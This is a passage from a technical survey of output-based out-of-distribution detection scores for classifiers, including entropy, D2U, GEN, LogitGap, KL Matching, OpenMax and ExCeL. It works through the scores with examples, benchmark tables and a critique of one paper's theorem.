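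A "no free lunch" theorem establishes that no fixed number of training examples is enough for all permitted cases if those cases can divide arbitrarily large sets of points into ID and OOD in every possible way, and can spread the probability within each region in any way.

These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks are better behaved. The results show that a distance-based detector needs a gap between ID and OOD inputs in the space where it measures distance. The feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues estimated violates this condition. The results give no reason to prefer single scores over full vectors.

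## Scoring the shape of the whole softmax vector

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes assigns 0.50 each to husky and malamute for a photograph of a sled dog. For a second image, it assigns 0.50 to husky and 0.01 to each of 50 other classes. Both images have an MSP of 0.50, but the first probably shows a familiar animal of unclear breed, while the second slightly resembles many things. A shape score separates them because it depends on how the remaining probability is distributed across the other classes.

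### Entropy

The best-known shape score is the Shannon entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, negated so that familiar inputs score higher. The sled dog image has an entropy of 0.69 and the second image 2.65. When the top probability is high, less probability is left to divide among the other classes, so entropy varies less. For example, the vectors (0.90, 0.10, 0) and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) have entropies of 0.33 and 0.39.

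With only ten classes, entropy is only slightly better than MSP. Zhan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six losses and tested each on CIFAR-100 and on images of house numbers. Entropy had a higher mean AUROC than MSP in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 points.

### Distance to the uniform vector

Entropy also measures how far a softmax vector is from the uniform vector u, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

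KL(p‖u) = Σ pᵢ ln(k pᵢ) = ln k − H(p)

Since ln k is the same for every input, this divergence and negated entropy rank inputs identically. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) lists both as scores for detecting requests that a dialogue system cannot handle. It also tries a variant that replaces the uniform vector with the class frequencies in the training data, for use when some classes are much more common than others. This variant also depends on which class each probability belongs to, so it is no longer a pure shape score.

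Yilmaz and Toraman (2022), in *D2U*, short for "distance to uniform", compared eight distances on the same kind of task. A request is *out of scope* if it matches none of the intents that the system knows, such as booking a restaurant. Their detector rejects a request if its softmax vector is too close to uniform. The distance that did best most often was a cross-entropy:

D2U(p) = −(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ

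The cat photograph from earlier, with logits (4, 2, 0), scores 2.14, and a uniform vector over three classes scores ln 3, or 1.10. Swapping p and u would make the cross-entropy ln k for every input, so it could not be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Several of the eight distances rank inputs identically. Euclidean and cosine distance from the uniform vector are both increasing functions of Σ pᵢ² alone, and so is the standard deviation of the entries, which Yilmaz and Toraman used as a baseline. All three had identical AUROCs on every dataset.

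The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to classify requests from six collections. Four of the collections had no out-of-scope requests, so the researchers added some from a fifth, CLINC. The figures are AUROCs, and the fourth column of scores is D2U with cross-entropy.

| Collection | Classes | MSP | Entropy | MSP with T = 1000 | D2U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 175 | 90.93% | 91.98% | 91.83% | 92.01% |
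| Banking | 77 | 94.92% | 96.66% | 96.15% | 97.03% |
| CLINC (mixed) | 150 | 95.34% | 95.90% | 96.16% | 96.32% |
| HWU64 (mixed) | 46 | 79.29% | 80.90% | 80.46% | 80.32% |
| SNIPS (voice assistant) | 7 | 95.45% | 95.70% | 96.20% | 96.33% |
| TOP (navigation) | 16 | 74.23% | 74.19% | 73.23% | 73.24% |
| Mean | | 88.36% | 89.22% | 89.01% | 89.21% |

Yilmaz and Toraman report that D2U beat every baseline on all six collections. For that result, they chose the best of the eight distances separately for each collection, which they acknowledge may favour their method. When D2U uses cross-entropy on every collection, its mean is practically the same as that of plain entropy. Both beat MSP by a little under one point on average, but neither beats it on the navigation requests.

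No shape score helps when an unfamiliar request gets almost all the probability in one class. Yilmaz and Toraman give an example from the navigation data, where the classifier assigned a question about skating rinks in the South Pacific to a known intent with high confidence. To address this, they also used D2U in training, with a loss that favors nearly uniform vectors for known out-of-scope requests. With cross-entropy as the distance, this raised the AUROC on the navigation data from 73.24% to 97.42%, a far larger gain than from any choice of post-hoc score. But this training requires examples of out-of-scope requests, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

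### GEN

*GEN*, short for "generalized entropy", reacts more strongly than Shannon entropy to small probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, sort the softmax entries from largest to smallest and sum over the top M classes:

G(p) = [p₁(1 − p₁)]^γ + … + [p_M(1 − p_M)]^γ

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and the score is −G(p). With γ = 0.1, the two vectors with an MSP of 0.90 work out as follows:

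- For (0.90, 0.10, 0), the first two entries each contribute 0.09^0.1 = 0.786 and the third contributes nothing, so G is about 1.57.
- For (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the first entry contributes 0.786 and the other two 0.737 each, so G is about 2.26.

G is 44% higher for the second vector, while Shannon entropy is only 21% higher.

The usual training losses are lowest when the softmax vector puts all its probability on the correct class, so inputs like the training data should produce nearly that vector. GEN magnifies small departures from it, so its score should pick out unfamiliar inputs.

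A small γ brings GEN close to counting the classes that have noticeable probability, because any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. GEN can therefore rank inputs differently from both MSP and entropy. It ranks (0.60, 0.40, 0), which has a G of 1.73, as more familiar than (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), while MSP and entropy give the opposite order. If the probability for ID inputs is often split between two similar classes, as it is for the sled dog, GEN's order is better.

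GEN is also a distance to the uniform vector when the sum covers all classes. The distance in question is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a function and its tangent:

D(p, u) = G(u) − G(p) + (p − u) · ∇G(u)

G is symmetric in the classes, so the entries of ∇G(u) are all equal. The entries of p − u sum to zero, so the last term is zero, leaving a constant minus G(p). The same calculation with Shannon entropy gives the KL divergence above.

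### Why GEN leaves out the smallest probabilities

GEN's sensitivity helps with the likely classes but is a problem with the unlikely ones. At γ = 0.1, a probability of one in a million still contributes 0.25 to G, nearly a third of what a probability of 0.90 contributes.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives 900 of them a probability of one in a million each. Together they hold less than a thousandth of the probability, but they add 226 to G. If each falls to one in ten million, they add only 180. The other 100 classes can contribute at most about 63, if they share the remaining probability equally. A trivial change in the probabilities of unlikely classes therefore lowers G by 46, which can outweigh real differences among the likely ones. The same change reduces the 900 classes' contribution to Shannon entropy by only 0.011.

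Liu, Lochman and Zach therefore sum over the top 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They report that some other scores also did better when they used only the largest logits, though the best fraction varied.

### The 2023 GEN benchmark

The test covered six ImageNet classifiers, three convolutional (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three transformers (Swin, ViT-B and DeiT). The OOD sets were the four from the ViM experiments: textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Each table cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, both averaged over the four sets.

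| Classifier | MSP | Entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97% / 78.69% | 78.61% / 80.94% | 80.00% / 81.00% |
| Swin | 87.58% / 43.36% | 89.60% / 34.40% | 91.46% / 32.28% |
| RepVGG | 78.02% / 70.83% | 79.01% / 71.81% | 81.33% / 66.00% |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99% / 68.10% | 78.82% / 66.41% | 82.75% / 62.08% |
| ViT-B | 89.33% / 41.89% | 91.91% / 30.41% | 94.31% / 26.14% |
| DeiT | 79.44% / 66.22% | 80.61% / 61.78% | 84.61% / 59.68% |
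| Mean | 81.56% / 61.52% | 83.09% / 57.63% | 85.74% / 54.53% |

The three AUROCs rank in the same order on every classifier, which is better evidence for shape scores than the ten-class results. GEN's headline gain of at least 3.5 points is over MSP, MaxLogit, the energy score and ODIN, while its mean gain over plain entropy is 2.65 points. GEN wasn't the best output-based score everywhere. The energy score beat it on ViT-B, reaching 94.89%.

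On BiT, GEN had a better AUROC than MSP but a worse FPR95, plausibly because some ID images resemble many classes. GEN penalises such images more than MSP does, so its threshold has to drop further to accept 95% of ID images.

GEN's whole advantage over entropy in the BiT average comes from ImageNet-O, where GEN's AUROC was 66.09%, entropy's 60.42% and MSP's 57.16%. On the other three sets, GEN averaged 84.64% and entropy 84.67%. ImageNet-O is an odd test for comparing other scores with MSP, because it consists of images on which classifiers make confident mistakes. Despite its higher AUROC on that set, GEN accepted 97.30% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold, slightly more than random scores would. On Swin, GEN beat entropy on all four sets.

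The usual protocol evaluates settings such as γ and M directly on the test sets, which is another reason for caution. Liu, Lochman and Zach acknowledged this flaw and ran a further test on two unseen collections of scene photographs. GEN still led the other scores that need no training data, but only by about one point.

GEN's designers also suggest that, because of neural collapse, features should add little information beyond the logits. Their results on BiT contradict this. Multiplying G by ViM's residual, which comes from the features, raised AUROC from 80.00% to 91.61% and cut FPR95 from 81.00% to 40.11%. KL-Matching and Mahalanobis distance, which both need training data, also did better than GEN on BiT. On Swin, the residual raised AUROC by only 2.33 points. GEN is therefore most attractive when a builder can see only the classifier's output, the situation they designed it for.

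### LogitGap

*LogitGap*, which Liang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is the average gap between the top logit and the next ones. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest and N classes in the calculation, it is

LogitGap(x) = ((z₁ − z₂) + … + (z₁ − z_N)) / (N − 1)

The cat's logits (4, 2, 0) have gaps of 2 and 4, so the score is 3. The sled dog's logits (4, 4, 0) have gaps of 0 and 4, so it scores 2.

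The motivation is that trained networks tend to produce a smaller gap between the top logit and the others for OOD images than for ID images. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the top logit averaged 9.02 for ID images, and the other logits averaged −0.12. For OOD images of house numbers, the averages were 5.51 and 0.84. The drop in the top logit accounts for most of the difference in the gap, and the rise in the other logits accounts for the rest.

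Because the softmax preserves differences between logits, each gap is also the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

z₁ − zⱼ = ln(p₁/pⱼ)

For the cat, ln(0.867/0.117) is 2 and ln(0.867/0.0159) is 4, the same two gaps as before. LogitGap is therefore a shape score.

Like GEN, this score works better without the unlikely classes. It weights every gap equally, so with all 1,000 classes, raising the runner-up's logit by 10 lowers the score about as much as raising every logit below the top one by 0.01.

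By default, they keep 20% of the classes when there are 100 or more, and half when there are only 10 or 20. They can also choose N without OOD data. They take 100 ID images and mix the features of images from different classes, usually adding noise, to make artificial OOD examples. They then pick the N for which the logits ranked second to N-th differ most, on average, between the ID images and the artificial examples. For ImageNet this gave N = 88, close to the 90 to 110 found with real OOD sets.

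### What MSP becomes at a very high temperature

LogitGap over all classes is an old score in a new form. At a very high temperature, MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit z̄, as the approximation given earlier for ODIN shows. That lead is the sum of all the gaps divided by k, so

MaxLogit − z̄ = ((k − 1)/k) × LogitGap

The factor (k − 1)/k is the same for every input, so MSP at a very high temperature and LogitGap rank inputs in the same order, apart from near ties. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* used temperatures of up to 1,000 in 2017, so its method, ODIN, already came close to this ranking. The derivation also holds for a softmax over the top N classes. LogitGap with truncation therefore ranks inputs like MSP over those classes at a very high temperature, and the truncation is the new part.

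Liang and colleagues' own results support this. Their main experiments used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images *zero-shot*, without training on the classes, by comparing each image with the class names and using the similarities as logits. MSP is called MCM in this setting. The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID.

| Score | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
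|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (MCM) | 79.67% | 75.85% | 80.98% |
| LogitGap, top 995 classes | 79.65% | 75.90% | 81.04% |
| LogitGap, top 195 classes | 76.81% | 72.45% | 76.38% |
| LogitGap, top 95 classes | 77.34% | 71.85% | 75.47% |
| LogitGap, top 5 classes | 83.26% | 81.80% | 82.49% |

When LogitGap uses nearly all the classes, it matches MSP to within 0.06 points on every set. This suggests that the MSP baseline applied the softmax directly to CLIP's similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax was already close to its high-temperature limit. All of LogitGap's advantage over MSP here comes from leaving out the unlikely classes.

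Liang and colleagues argue that truncation is not the whole explanation, citing a test on sound recordings with 25 ID classes. Restricting MSP to the top five classes raised its FPR95 from 26.40% to 27.90%, while LogitGap over five classes reached 17.50%. The derivation also accounts for this result. At an ordinary temperature, the few largest terms dominate the softmax, so removing the small ones makes little difference. Truncation helps only if the untruncated score gives the unlikely classes substantial weight, as LogitGap does and as MSP does at a high temperature.

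The same algebra explains a near tie in the dialogue results. In terms of the logits, D2U with cross-entropy is

D2U = energy score − z̄ = (MaxLogit − z̄) − ln MSP

The term in brackets is the high-temperature ranking, and −ln MSP is close to zero for confident predictions. On five of the six collections, D2U's AUROC differs by less than 0.2 points from that of MSP at a temperature of 1,000.

### The LogitGap theorem and the lost magnitudes

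Liang and colleagues state a theorem that, for logits between −1 and 1, LogitGap's FPR95 is never higher than MSP's if the temperature exceeds 2(k − 1). They add that LogitGap's advantage grows with temperature. But the theorem covers LogitGap over all classes, and this version ranks inputs the same way as MSP as the temperature goes to infinity, so any advantage must disappear.

The theorem also fails at finite temperatures. One counterexample has three classes and a temperature of 5, above the required 4. Every ID input has the logits (1, 0, 0), and every OOD input has (1, 0.9, −1).

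| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP with T = 5 | 0.379 | 0.377 | 0% |
| LogitGap, all classes | 1.00 | 1.05 | 100% |

MSP separates the two groups perfectly and LogitGap ranks them in the wrong order. The error in the proof is a confusion of necessary and sufficient conditions. The argument needs

T × (1 − 1/(kλ)) ≥ 2(k − 1)

where λ is MSP's threshold. This implies that T is greater than 2(k − 1), but the proof treats that consequence as if it were enough. The condition itself can never hold for a threshold that some input reaches, because with logits between −1 and 1 the left side is at most 2(k − 1)/k.

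Liang and colleagues' example of magnitudes lost in the softmax has a similar weakness. It compares the logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have an MSP of 0.70 even though every logit in the second set is higher. But LogitGap is also nearly the same for both, at 1.540 and 1.543, because subtracting logits removes a common offset just as the softmax does.

None of this makes LogitGap a bad detector. It means that the case for it rests on experiments.

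### How much LogitGap gains

These are averages over each experiment's OOD sets, with AUROC first and FPR95 second.

| Classifier | MSP | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.83% / 37.17% | 90.62% / 34.91% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.60% / 57.40% | 80.28% / 55.42% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.62% / 49.06% | 84.65% / 47.60% |
| CLIP, ImageNet, semantic shift | 77.15% / 78.83% | 79.23% / 75.18% |
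| CLIP, ImageNet, far-OOD | 90.74% / 43.67% | 90.76% / 43.41% |

LogitGap is ahead in every row, but its AUROC gain is 0.03 points or less in two of them. The gain is clearest with CLIP on new classes in a familiar style, and was even larger on a bigger CLIP model, where AUROC rose from 80.77% to 83.42%. The far-OOD result improved to 91.08% and 41.09% when Liang and colleagues used the artificial OOD examples to choose N instead of keeping 20% of the classes.

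In the CIFAR-10 test, GEN's AUROC of 90.30% fell between the other two, but its FPR95 of 41.04% was worse than MSP's. GEN showed the same pattern on BiT. A builder who must accept 95% of ID inputs could therefore let in more OOD inputs by switching from MSP to GEN, even though GEN has the higher AUROC.

### When a service returns only the top few probabilities

Many commercial classifiers return only a short list, such as the five most likely classes with their probabilities. This rules out MaxLogit and the energy score, which need the logits' offset; ODIN's change to the input, which needs gradients; and D2U with cross-entropy, which needs every probability.

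MSP remains available, and it carries some information about the missing classes because the softmax denominator includes every class. A user can check this by seeing whether the returned probabilities usually sum to less than one. If they always sum to exactly one, the service may have rescaled them over the short list, and the top value then shows only how the listed classes compare.

GEN and LogitGap can use the short list as it is, with M or N set to its length. Rescaling the probabilities doesn't affect LogitGap, because their ratios stay the same. But five classes may be far too few. In the CLIP experiment, LogitGap over the top five did worse than plain MSP, with an average FPR95 of 82.52% against 78.83%. The difference between the two largest probabilities did even worse, with an AUROC of 67.91% against MSP's 77.15%. If the service lets users request more classes, requesting 10% to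 20% of all classes would match the settings that worked for GEN and LogitGap on ImageNet.

The short list gives only upper and lower bounds on the entropy. Suppose a service with 1,000 classes returns its top three probabilities, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. These contribute 0.68 to the entropy, and the other 997 classes share the remaining 0.10. The entropy is lowest, at 0.98, if two of those classes have 0.05 each, and highest, at 1.60, if all 997 share equally. A simple substitute is to treat the remainder as one extra class, which gives 0.91. This is below the true value, but detection requires only a consistent ranking, and the builder can set the threshold on ID inputs scored the same way.

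Rounding affects these scores more than it affects MSP. If a service rounds to three decimals, a probability of 0.0004 becomes zero. GEN then loses a contribution of 0.46, and LogitGap divides by zero. Replacing zeros with half the rounding step, here 0.0005, keeps LogitGap finite, but all classes below that level are then treated as equally likely.

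## Comparing the softmax vector with a typical profile for each class

Shape scores can't distinguish (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) from (0.70, 0.01, 0.29), the two cat predictions whose runners-up are dog and truck. A detector can distinguish them by storing a typical softmax vector for each class and measuring how far a new vector is from it.

### KL Matching

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed *KL Matching* in the same paper as MaxLogit. They reasoned that a classifier is more confident when predicting some classes than others, so a top probability of 0.70 can be normal for one class and unusual for another. The method has four steps.

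1. Run a set of held-out ID inputs through the classifier. They don't need labels.
2. Group the softmax vectors by predicted class.
3. Average the vectors in each group to get a template d_c for every class c.
4. For a new input with softmax vector p, compute the KL divergence from each template and keep the smallest:

KL(p‖d_c) = p₁ ln(p₁/d_c₁) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/d_cₖ)

A larger value means a less familiar input. The table compares the two vectors above with three templates.

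| Template | (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) | (0.70, 0.01, 0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat: (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) | 0 | 0.94 |
| Dog: (0.29, 0.70, 0.01) | 0.36 | 1.55 |
| Truck: (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 3.90 | 2.62 |

The first vector scores 0 and the second 0.94. The truck entry contributes 0.98 (0.29 × ln 29), because its probability is 29 times the typical value for a cat. The missing dog probability contributes only −0.03. KL Matching is therefore much more sensitive to probability in an unexpected class than to missing probability in an expected one.

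This comparison also counts unusually high confidence as a departure from the template. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores 0.36 against the cat template, so it ranks as less familiar than the vector for a typical cat image, which has a lower top probability. This could help with a class like "grasper" in the surgical images, where OOD inputs got higher probabilities than real graspers did.

The same property can do harm when a classifier is nearly always highly confident. Suppose most real cats get a probability close to 1, but a few difficult ones lower the template to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). KL Matching then gives a typical cat at (1, 0, 0) a score of 0.030 and an unfamiliar input at (0.95, 0.035, 0.015) a score of 0.006. It therefore ranks the cat as more anomalous than the unfamiliar input, while MSP ranks them correctly.

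Because it works on probabilities, KL Matching also can't detect a weak response to every class.

### OpenMax and the class means of the logits

The idea of a typical response for each class is older than KL Matching. Bendale and Boult used it in 2015 for *OpenMax*, which compares logit vectors with class means. (They call the layer "penultimate", but as *MetaMax* (2022), a later variant, explains, they take its values immediately before the softmax, so these are the logits.)

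In Bendale and Boult's example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for hammerheads, great white sharks, other large fish and whales, while those for birds and baseballs stay low. They expected most classes to have a fairly consistent pattern of this kind, and OpenMax uses these patterns.

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve converts any distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
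3. For a new input, take the ten classes with the highest logits and reduce each logit in proportion to its outlier probability. The reduction is strongest for the top class and fades with rank.
4. Give the total amount removed to an extra "unknown" class, and apply the softmax to all k + 1 values.
5. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the top logit is 10, all the others are 0, and the outlier probability for the top class is 0.8. The rank weight for the top class is 0.9, so the logit loses 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 and falls to 2.8. The unknown class receives the 7.2 and wins. (The formula in the paper seems to contain a misprint, because it uses one minus the outlier probability. Anyone who codes it as printed will penalise typical inputs and spare the outliers.)

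The Weibull step puts distances for tight and loose classes on a common scale, which thresholds set class by class can also do.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with about 57% accuracy. They mixed 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images with 15,000 from categories that AlexNet had not learned and 15,000 "fooling" images, in which people see no recognizable object but which receive near-certain predictions. OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images (4.3%) than the best threshold on the softmax probability did.

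OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. Making such an image raises the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes, so the overall pattern doesn't match the class's typical profile. Unknown classes closely related to known ones were much harder to reject. An unknown species of shark produces nearly the same pattern as a known one, and Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject it. They kept the ordinary probability threshold in the last step partly for this reason.

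### A three-way test on ImageNet

Liu, Lochman and Zach's 2023 benchmark for GEN also included KL Matching and Mahalanobis distance, so it compares a single probability, a class profile and a feature distance on the same networks. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over the benchmark's four OOD sets.

| Classifier | MSP | KL Matching | Mahalanobis | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97% / 78.69% | 83.39% / 56.45% | 86.53% / 53.77% | 80.00% / 81.00% |
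| Swin | 87.58% / 43.36% | 88.80% / 47.06% | 92.11% / 40.74% | 91.46% / 32.28% |
| RepVGG | 78.02% / 70.83% | 81.29% / 61.65% | 85.91% / 59.80% | 81.33% / 66.00% |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99% / 68.10% | 82.66% / 64.83% | 88.11% / 56.38% | 82.75% / 62.08% |
| ViT-B | 89.33% / 41.89% | 90.81% / 36.04% | 95.96% / 19.68% | 94.31% / 26.14% |
| DeiT | 79.44% / 66.22% | 83.46% / 64.66% | 85.08% / 72.75% | 84.61% / 59.68% |

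(The averages across networks that the paper prints for methods needing training data don't match their own columns, so the figures for each network are the ones to use.)

On all six networks, KL Matching has a higher AUROC than MSP and a lower one than Mahalanobis distance. Its gain over MSP ranges from 1.2 points on Swin to 6.4 on BiT. It trails Mahalanobis distance by at least 3 points on every network except DeiT. The output layer and the softmax remove information that no comparison of softmax vectors can recover, which may account for part of that gap.

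The FPR95 results are less consistent. On Swin, KL Matching accepted more OOD images than MSP at the 95% threshold on all four OOD sets. On OpenImage-O, for example, it accepted 39.93% and MSP accepted 34.81%, although KL Matching's AUROC was slightly better there. ID images with unusual profiles would have this effect, since they get poor scores and lower the threshold. Similarly, on DeiT, Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUROC of the four scores but the worst FPR95.

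### How much class identity adds

KL Matching compares each input with a thousand class profiles. GEN uses no profiles and ignores which class each probability belongs to, yet it has a higher AUROC on five of the six networks. The difference is less than 0.1 points on two of those five, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D.

Class identity may still be useful, because the two scores also differ in other ways. GEN magnifies small probabilities, while KL Matching gives them little weight unless the template entry is far smaller. KL Matching also penalises unusual confidence, whereas GEN rewards it. A cleaner test would sort the entries of every vector before building the templates and computing the divergence, which would remove only class identity. Liu, Lochman and Zach did not run this test.

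The best evidence for templates comes from BiT, where KL Matching beat GEN by 3.4 points of AUROC and accepted far fewer OOD images. With iNaturalist plant photographs as the OOD set, KL Matching accepted 33.19% of them at the 95% threshold, compared with 68.32% for GEN and 64.53% for MSP.

### Results on other benchmarks

KL Matching does worse with fewer classes. Zhang and colleagues tested it in OpenOOD v1.5 on four ID datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC for near-OOD inputs, then for far-OOD inputs.

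| ID dataset | Classes | MSP | KL Matching | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.03% / 90.73% | 79.19% / 82.68% | 87.62% / 89.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.27% / 77.76% | 76.56% / 76.24% | 76.41% / 79.48% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.34% / 90.13% | 80.76% / 88.53% | 80.27% / 90.20% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.02% / 85.23% | 76.64% / 87.60% | 74.77% / 89.26% |

On CIFAR-10, KL Matching trails MSP by more than 8 points. The gap shrinks on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, and KL Matching leads slightly on ImageNet, which has 1,000. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 95% of test images correctly, so most of its softmax vectors are probably close to one-hot. The reversed ranking described above is therefore a likely cause of the gap on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has many similar classes, so its softmax vectors contain more of the pattern that templates need. The datasets also differ in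 other ways, and the ImageNet network was larger than the other three.

Hendrycks and colleagues' own results depend heavily on one OOD set. On ImageNet, KL Matching had a mean AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for MaxLogit. That lead comes entirely from the set of computer-generated blobs, where KL Matching scored 99% and MaxLogit 79%. On the other five sets, MaxLogit averaged 89.0% and KL Matching 86.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues judged the two methods similar overall and chose MaxLogit for the rest of their work because it needs no extra data.

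Profile comparison is weak on near-OOD inputs, as Bendale and Boult's shark example would suggest. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) compared KL Matching with MSP on 14 OOD sets, using BiT with a newly trained output layer. KL Matching averaged 78.9% and MSP 78.3%. KL Matching did better on textures (83.2% against 76.9%) and microorganisms (89.0% against 81.7%), but worse on unfamiliar species of arachnids (69.5% against 76.7%) and insects (67.7% against 72.5%). ImageNet includes many spiders and insects, so the model probably spreads its probability over much the same classes for a new species as for a known one.

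*RankOOD* (2025) reports ImageNet-200 error rates separately for each OOD set, and they only partly fit this pattern. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, KL Matching had an FPR95 of 62.33%, compared with 43.65% for MSP. On iNaturalist, a far-OOD set, the two were almost level, at 26.66% and 26.48%. On OpenImage-O, also far-OOD, KL Matching was again clearly worse, at 45.81% compared with 35.23%.

OpenMax and KL Matching can also give very different results. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, OpenMax had an average AUROC of 91.33% and KL Matching 80.92%. The gap was widest on synthetic images, at 93.17% against 78.68%. OpenMax uses the logits and can therefore detect a weak response to every class, which may explain its advantage on synthetic images. The two methods were nearly equal on FPR99, a stricter version of FPR95 that uses 99% in place of 95%, with 71.37% for OpenMax and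 71.97% for KL Matching.

### When an average is a poor template

A template needs enough examples to estimate its small entries, because those entries have a large effect on the divergence. Suppose a class has ten held-out images and none of them resembles a certain other class, so the template's entry for that other class is one in a million. If the network then gives that other class a probability of 0.05 on a new ID image, this adds 0.05 × ln 50,000 = 0.54 to the image's divergence. If a larger sample had shown the true average to be one in a thousand, it would add only 0.20. Mixing a little of the uniform vector into every template reduces this error. KL Matching groups images by predicted class, so a class that the network rarely predicts may have no template.

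Using the same images for the templates and the ID test set causes the opposite error. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues point out that with one image per class, each image is its own template and scores exactly 0. The effect is milder with more images but still matters. Suppose the model gives a class a probability of 0.30 on one image in a group of 50 and 0.00001 on the others. That one image raises the template's entry for the class to about 0.006, which reduces the entry's contribution to the image's divergence from 3.09 to 1.17 and makes the image look more typical than it is. OOD images aren't used to build the templates, so their divergences don't shrink in this way, and the measured AUROC comes out too high.

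Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues therefore built their templates from the training images. But networks are usually more confident on images they were trained on, so these templates are too sharp for new inputs. A held-out set used for neither training nor testing avoids both problems.

More data doesn't help if a class has several typical patterns. Bendale and Boult mention that a baseball on a desk may activate different related classes from a baseball in a pitcher's hand. Suppose the classes are baseball, desk and glove, and half of the baseball images give (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) while the other half give (0.70, 0.01, 0.29). The template is then (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). Both real patterns have a divergence of 0.16 from it, while a vector equal to the template has a divergence of 0, even though no baseball image produces it.

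Bendale and Boult expected one mean per class to work reasonably well. They argued that a shark with open jaws and a shark seen from the side look very different, but both resemble other sharks more than they resemble birds. If one mean represents a class poorly, a builder can cluster the vectors within that class and store several templates, but each template is then based on fewer examples.

Storage and computation become a problem with very many classes, because both grow with the square of the number of classes. Each template has one entry per class, and the detector compares every input with every template. For 1,000 classes, the templates take up only 4 megabytes at 32-bit precision. For 20,000 classes, they take up 1.6 gigabytes, and every input needs 400 million multiplications. Comparing each input only with the templates of its few most likely classes, much as OpenMax does, avoids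 most of the computation but doesn't reduce the storage.

### Class rankings in ExCeL

A detector can also record the order of the classes and ignore their probabilities. *ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023) is based on the observation that the classes below the top one follow a more predictable order for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. In CIFAR-100, for instance, bear often ranks high when the prediction is elephant or camel.

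For each class c, ExCeL builds a table from the correctly classified training images. The entry for class i and rank j is the share of those images in which class i comes j-th. Since training images give noisy counts, ExCeL then replaces each share with one of four values. With C classes, a random order would put any given class at any given rank with probability 1/(C − 1), and the rules are:

- at least 5 times the random share: 10/(C − 1)
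- between 1 and 5 times the random share: 1/(C − 1)
- above zero but below the random share: −1/(C − 1)
- zero: −10/(C − 1)

For elephants, bear comes second in about 8% of images, third in another 8% and fourth in another 8%. The random share is 1/99, or about 1%, so bear earns the full reward of 0.10 at each of these ranks. The rank score of a new input is the sum of the values for its whole order of classes, taken from the table for its predicted class. The final score is

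ExCeL(x) = 0.8 × rank score + 0.2 × MaxLogit

Karunanayake and colleagues tuned the weight and the constants 5 and 10 on validation data. The table lists AUROCs for near-OOD inputs, then for far-OOD inputs.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 81.05% / 79.67% | 82.90% / 91.11% |
| GEN | 81.31% / 79.68% | 83.68% / 91.36% |
| ExCeL | 80.70% / 82.04% | 82.40% / 91.97% |

ExCeL, which adds the rank score to MaxLogit, improved far-OOD detection on both datasets but slightly weakened near-OOD detection. Karunanayake and colleagues attribute the decline to near-OOD inputs resembling the training classes and so producing similar rankings. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the far-OOD improvement over MaxLogit was clear for textures and house numbers but very small for photographs of scenes.

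This comparison isolates class identity fairly well, unlike the one between GEN and KL Matching. If the order of the lower classes carried no information, the rank score would add only noise to MaxLogit. The far-OOD gains of 2.4 and 0.9 points are therefore direct but modest evidence that the identity of the lower classes is useful.

ExCeL needs far more storage than KL Matching because it keeps a full table of classes and ranks for every class. The number of entries is the cube of the number of classes, so there are a million for CIFAR-100 and a billion for ImageNet. The counts for ImageNet are also too sparse. With about 1,200 training images per class and 999 possible ranks, roughly 30% of the entries would be zero by chance even if every order were equally likely, and each zero would carry the maximum penalty. With CIFAR-100's 500 images per class, less than 1% of the entries would be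 zero by chance.

### Neighbours and likelihoods in logit space

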